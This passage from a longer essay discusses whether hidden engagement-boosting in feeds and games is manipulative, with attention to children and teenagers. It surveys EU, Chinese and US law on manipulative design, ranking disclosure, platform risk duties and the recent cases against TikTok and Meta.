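Trickery in games is often not wrong. A footballer who feints or a poker player who bluffs is doing something the other players have agreed to allow. People who buy a horror game want to be deceived about what is behind the door. Many people would also accept a game that secretly makes itself easier, since telling players that a monster had been weakened would spoil their victory.

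However, players accept these tricks for the sake of the game, and that limits what they accept. A poker player agrees to other players' bluffs but not to a dealer who stacks the deck. A matchmaker that arranges an easy win because a player is about to quit is more like the dealer, particularly if the game also displays a rank meant to reflect skill. This fits well with the philosopher Patricia Greenspan's suggestion, mentioned in the encyclopedia, that manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of the relationship, which differ from one relationship to another.

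People don't agree to anything comparable when they open a feed. They use feeds to follow the news, keep up with friends and find work, and they act on what they read. Hidden ranking can give them false beliefs about the world, which being matched with weak opponents in Call of Duty does not. For example, a reader who sees few posts about a strike may conclude that it is small.

The difference is one of degree. Someone who opens a video app to be entertained for ten minutes is in a fairly similar position to a player, and may not care how the app chooses the videos. Some players, meanwhile, have jobs or large sums of money that depend on their results. In both settings, people accept concealment that gives them the experience they came for, but they have not agreed to concealment meant to keep them there after they would rather have left.

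### Children

Almost every argument for the companies is weaker when the user is a child. A ten-year-old's decision to keep watching is poor evidence of what is good for them, which is why parents set bedtimes. Children can't give meaningful consent to terms of service. A parent who lets a child use an app has agreed to the app as they understand it, and can't detect a hidden midnight boost to some content any better than anyone else can.

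Disclosure also does less for children. Susser and his co-authors define an influence as hidden if a person couldn't easily become aware of it, and by that definition far more of a feed is hidden from a ten-year-old than from an adult. A published table of engagement weights is useless to a child, though it may help a parent or a regulator.

One reply is that adults manipulate children all the time. Klenk suspects that this is often permissible, because young children don't yet grasp the reasons for what they have to do. A father who turns tooth-brushing into a race isn't wronging anyone, but he is trying to get the child's teeth clean and will explain the reason once the child can follow it. A company that keeps the same child watching for an extra hour benefits from that hour, and has no comparable claim to be acting on the child's behalf.

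Teenagers are a harder case. A fifteen-year-old can understand why a company wants them to stay on its app, and may resent being treated like a small child, but may still have trouble resisting, as did the adults who set limits on their own phones. Apps often can't tell a fifteen-year-old from a thirty-year-old, so a boost aimed at people who have trouble stopping will reach many teenagers whether or not the company intends it to. A manager who knows this and launches the boost anyway can't excuse it by saying it was aimed at adults.

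## What the law forbids and what it makes platforms disclose

A video app manager who secretly boosts cliffhangers after 11 p.m. may wrong viewers without breaking any law. Three kinds of rule could apply: bans on manipulation, duties to disclose how a ranking works, and duties to assess and reduce a service's risks. A company can satisfy one kind and breach another. If the app accurately described the boost in its terms of service, it would meet a duty to disclose but do nothing about viewers' lost sleep.

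Most of these rules require a regulator to show that a practice misled people, impaired their choices or put them at risk, and few forbid secrecy itself.

| Rule | Kind | Can secrecy alone breach it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Ban on manipulative design | No, the practice must also deceive people or impair their choices |
| Same act, Article 27 | Disclosure | Yes, if the company hides one of its main criteria |
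| Same act, Articles 34 and 35 | Risk | No |
| Same act, Article 38 | Choice of feed | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Ban on manipulative AI | No, it requires actual or likely significant harm |
| China's 2022 rules | All three | Yes, if the company hides the basic principles of its ranking |
| US consumer-protection law | Ban on deceptive and unfair practices | Only if the silence misleads users about something that matters to them |
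| New York and California feed laws | Limits on feeds for minors | No |

### Bans on manipulation in the EU

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Under Article 25, a platform may not design, organise or operate its interface in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The text from the Council of the EU lists three practices on which the European Commission may issue guidelines: giving some choices more prominence, asking users again after they have chosen, and making a service harder to leave than to join. None of these concerns the order of a feed. But a platform organises and operates its feed as well as its buttons, so the wording can plausibly cover ranking.

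The ban doesn't depend on intent. *Recital 67*, an explanatory passage at the front of the act, describes practices that distort choices "either on purpose or in effect". The social app that raised its reply weight without asking why users stayed could therefore breach Article 25, although some philosophers wouldn't call its conduct manipulation. A regulator would still have to show that the weight impaired users' ability to choose, and longer sessions alone wouldn't be enough evidence.

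A bigger obstacle is that Article 25 exempts any practice already covered by EU data-protection law or by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the general EU law against misleading and aggressive selling. That directive protects consumers' commercial decisions. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes an interpretation under which continuing to use a service is such a decision. If that is right, a feed that manipulates people into continuing to scroll may fall under the directive and outside Article 25. It would still be unlawful if unfair, but national consumer authorities, rather than the Commission, would normally pursue it.

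Article 25 has had some effect despite the exemption. EDRi's *New research shows online platforms use manipulative design to influence users* (2025) reports that the Dutch group Bits of Freedom found possible breaches on Facebook, Snapchat, TikTok and other platforms. The group also sued Meta, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered the company to let Dutch users keep a feed that isn't based on profiling, instead of returning them to the recommended one. Two months later the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its paid blue checkmarks misled people about which accounts it had verified. A hidden boost would be much harder to prove than either of these practices, because users could see the badge and could see their feed setting reset.

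Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. To be banned, a system must use techniques that people aren't conscious of, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The techniques must materially distort behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion can be either the system's objective or its effect. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

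The midnight boost could meet the conditions on technique and distortion, since it secretly targets people who have trouble stopping. Significant harm is harder to show, because one late night probably wouldn't qualify, though months of lost sleep for a fifteen-year-old might. The act also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a social or economic situation, so an adult's poor self-control wouldn't count by itself. The social app's reply weight would be harder to bring under Article 5, because its team did not purposefully manipulate anyone and quarrels that people regret rarely amount to significant harm.

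### What users and researchers can find out

Article 27 of the DSA comes closest to a rule against hidden rankings. Platforms must set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. They must give the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have to change the parameters. The article doesn't require platforms to publish their weights.

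Secretly changing the weights will therefore often be lawful under Article 27. Suppose the social app states in its terms that it favours posts a user is likely to reply to, share or like, with replies counting most. That description remains true if the app raises the reply weight from 5 to 13.5. "Most significant" is also hard to define, because the largest weights can belong to rare actions, such as copying a link, that add little to most posts' scores.

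Overrides raise a similar problem. Twitter could hardly have left the multiplier of 1,000 for Elon Musk's posts out of an honest description of its ranking, though it applied the multiplier months before Article 27 took effect for the company. TikTok could more easily argue that its "heating" of chosen videos, which accounted for 1 to 2 percent of views, was too minor to mention. The midnight boost may barely affect the average user's feed while determining most of what its targets see after 11 p.m., and Article 27 doesn't specify which users' feeds to consider when deciding whether it must be disclosed.

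The company takes a greater risk if it gives a false reason. It would do so if it stated in the app's terms that replies count because they show interest, when its records showed that it had kept the weight on replies because quarrels made people stay.

Under Article 17, a platform that demotes a post because it is illegal or breaks the platform's rules must normally tell the person who posted it and give reasons. The platform doesn't have to notify readers, or anyone whose post drops because it has boosted another.

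Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option for each recommender system that isn't based on profiling. Profiling means automatically evaluating a person from their data. The company can still make the personalised feed the default. A feed without profiling can also contain hidden adjustments, because a platform needs no data about viewers to multiply the ranking scores of one celebrity's posts by 1,000 for everybody.

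Regulators and researchers can see much more than users can. Under Article 40, the Commission and the regulator in the country where the company is based can require a very large platform to hand over data needed to check compliance. They can also make it explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. Researchers can apply to the national regulator for access to internal data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. Their project must help identify systemic risks in the EU or assess the measures against them.

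If the regulator approves, it sends the company a request. The company has 15 days to seek an amendment on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. A company that seeks an amendment must propose an alternative, and the regulator then has 15 days to decide. The Commission's detailed rules, in force since October 2025, list the results of A/B tests among the data researchers might request, so researchers could learn more about a company's aims this way than from any published formula. Ehlen, Riede and McHugh, lawyers at the firm Freshfields, expect data requests to cause further difficulties for both platforms and regulators.

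Researchers, including those outside universities, have an easier route to information that is already public on a platform. The Commission's fine on X also covered X's failure to provide this access.

### Duties to assess and reduce risk

Very large platforms must also assess the systemic risks of their services under Article 34 and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them under Article 35. These risks include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and platforms must consider how their recommender systems contribute to them. They must repeat the assessment every year and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

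Whether a company breaches these articles depends on the harm a change could do, regardless of whether the company disclosed it. Routine tests of how much replies count in the ranking probably fall below the threshold of critical impact, but a redesign as broad as Facebook's 2018 move to "meaningful social interactions" might well exceed it.

The company pays an independent auditor to check its compliance every year. It must publish the audit report and its risk assessment, but may remove confidential information from the public versions as long as regulators get the full ones. A company could therefore study the risks of a particular boost and report it to the Commission without ever telling users.

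### The cases against TikTok, Facebook and Instagram

The Commission has relied mainly on these risk duties in its cases about engagement. In February 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design breached the DSA. It objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender system, and said TikTok had not properly assessed how they could harm users, including children. TikTok called the findings categorically false. *TikTok under the DSA* (2026) reads them as showing the Commission's interest in how platforms use design to control behaviour and engagement.

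The Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Facebook and Instagram on 10 July. It has not made a final decision, so the headline of Moon (2026), *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal*, overstates the finding.

On 6 November the European Commission alleged, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, that the feed creates "rabbit holes" by recommending more videos about sadness, isolation or body image the more someone interacts with them. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender system, and they believed it was the first such action anywhere.

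Investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. They concluded that TikTok's methods for varying the feed don't work, that refreshing it helps only briefly, and that pressing "not interested" stops working after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly ask for instead of signals such as how long they watch.

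One official said the team "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". That makes sense for a case about risk, where the regulator has to show how the feed affects people and what the company did about it. Proving that TikTok had secretly raised a ranking weight would take different evidence. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, much as companies do with their ranking formulas.

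TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed*, 2026). It also said in a statement that it gave users "direct and intuitive control over their content experience" (Dittmer, *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, 2026). The findings about the "not interested" button contradict this claim of control most directly. TikTok can now examine the evidence and respond.

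None of these findings is final. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, which took in about $200 billion in 2025, the ceiling would be around $12 billion. TikTok doesn't publish its revenue. A company can also offer binding commitments to settle a case. Dittmer, who is critical of TikTok, argues that enforcement is slow because the act relies on companies' own risk reports, sets no clear standards in advance, and leaves regulators to prove that the companies' measures fall short.

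Records of experiments could help to prove what a company knew. Martin describes a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review. The review found that the company had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10 percent of users. The control group included Chase Nasca, an American 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022. Using a control group is the normal way to test whether a safety measure works. But once the results show that it does, the company knows of a way to reduce the risk, and any delay in giving it to everyone becomes harder to defend.

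### New EU laws under discussion

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and apply directly in every member state. It would keep the directive's substance and add new rules, including rules on manipulative and addictive design. It would also write into law that continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision.

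EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 of the proposal resembles the DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces. Unlike that ban, it would apply to every business with an online interface and would not exempt practices covered by consumer law. It could therefore cover a game that secretly adjusts its matchmaking or difficulty, even if the game isn't an online platform under the DSA. The Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover for certain infringements that extend across much of the EU. Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply a year after entering into force.

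The proposal is less strict about addictive features. Article 17 covers features such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and streaks, and largely requires companies to let users turn them off, according to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. The Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because of concerns about business models and consumers' experience. Of the respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58 percent wanted consumers to opt in.

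Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the digital-rights network EDRi, fears that user controls will become as tiresome as cookie banners and eventually be used as an argument for weakening the law. Off switches are also of limited use against hidden ranking changes. People can turn off autoplay because they notice it, but they can't look for a switch to stop a midnight boost they have never heard of. The general ban on manipulation would have to cover such a boost, and Domínguez de Olazábal wants the law to make clear that offering an off switch is no defence to a breach of that ban.

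The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act in September 2026. Its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* describes the aim as protecting minors from risky digital services and AI systems. Existing law requires platforms open to minors to ensure a high level of safety. Galissaire (2026) notes in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* that guidelines from July 2025 recommend adapting recommender systems for this purpose.

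The new act would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told reporters that this provision came directly from the TikTok investigation. Read literally, the word "solely" would permit a formula in which watch time and likes supply 99 percent of the score and a survey answer supplies the rest. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the Digital Fairness Act are the first to use the term "addictive design" in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text.

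### China's rules on recommendation algorithms

China has regulated addiction and manipulated rankings since 1 March 2022, when rules from its internet regulator and three other agencies took effect. Article 8 forbids algorithmic models that induce users to become addicted or spend too much. Article 14 bans companies from using algorithms to block information, over-recommend it, or manipulate search rankings and lists of trending topics. Neither ban requires proof that a particular user came to harm.

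Companies must also tell users that they use recommendation algorithms and publish the algorithms' basic principles, purposes and main workings. They must let users turn personalised recommendations off. Services that can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the regulator. Under the rules as written, a secret midnight boost could breach the ban on inducing addiction, and hiding the main purpose of a ranking could breach the duty to publish it. A small change to a reply weight might breach neither rule, since the public description can be as general as in Europe.

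For many breaches, the fine is at most 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000), which is small for a large company, though regulators can also order a service to stop posting new information. The rules forbid platforms from secretly manipulating their lists of trending topics, but they don't make rankings neutral. They also require platforms to promote "mainstream values" and show approved material in prominent places, which may mean arranging the trending list to suit the government.

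Two months after the rules took effect, a Chinese video app began the sleep-reminder campaign that ended up raising its night-time use. The campaign shows why it is hard to apply a ban on inducing addiction by looking at a company's intentions or code.

### Consumer law and jury verdicts in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on recommender systems, so most cases rely on older laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states can act against deceptive and unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Leaving out a fact can also be deceptive. Under the federal standard, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

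Concealment can violate deception law without proof that anyone became addicted. A shopping-video app that promises to show "what you love" while ranking by predicted purchases might be misleading its users, even if they spend less time on the app as a result. But failing to disclose one ranking weight among dozens probably isn't deceptive unless the omission makes another of the company's statements misleading. In an unfairness case, secrecy matters because people can't easily avoid a boost they don't know about. States including Kentucky have sued Meta and TikTok on such grounds, and Kentucky's complaint contains the allegation about attractive faces.

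In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer-protection law, including by misleading people about the safety of its apps, and set penalties of $375 million. The same month, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their services and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said their apps had harmed her as a child. The companies disputed the verdicts.

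The New Mexico case covered concealment, but Meta had allegedly concealed danger to children rather than a particular ranking rule. The young woman in the Los Angeles case could not have won just by showing that the companies hid how their feeds worked, because negligence requires an injury. TikTok has settled with Alabama, but European officials told reporters that the agreement doesn't address the recommender system in as much depth as their own case does.

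### Limits on feeds for minors, and the companies' defences

New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. Broadly, they define such a feed as one that selects or orders posts using information about the user or their device. The definition does not depend on secrecy, so a personalised feed is restricted even if the company publishes all its ranking weights. A hidden boost may fall outside the definition if it ignores personal data. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand while a challenge continued.

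One of companies' two main defences against American laws and lawsuits is Section 230 of a 1996 law, which says that an online service may not be treated as the publisher of information that someone else provides. Courts disagree about whether this protects recommendations. In 2024 one federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech and so fell outside the protection, while others have treated ranking as part of publishing. In the federal litigation over teenagers' use of social media, a judge ruled in 2023 that Section 230 barred claims about algorithms that promote addictive engagement but allowed claims about weak parental controls. Section 230 is a weaker defence when a company has made false statements of its own.

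The other defence is freedom of speech under the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court wrote that a platform expresses itself when it arranges a feed according to its own standards for content. The Court did not decide whether the same is true of an algorithm that responds only to how users behave. A ranker that only maximises watch time might therefore have weaker protection than one that its owner adjusts to promote favoured opinions, even though many users would object more to the adjustments.

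Free speech protections also limit what the law can make platforms disclose. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation, because the requirement forced them to speak on controversial subjects. A duty to publish engagement weights might be more likely to survive a challenge, since courts are more lenient about requiring purely factual statements, and the weight on a reply is a number. Companies would have a stronger objection if a state also required them to explain why they had chosen that number.
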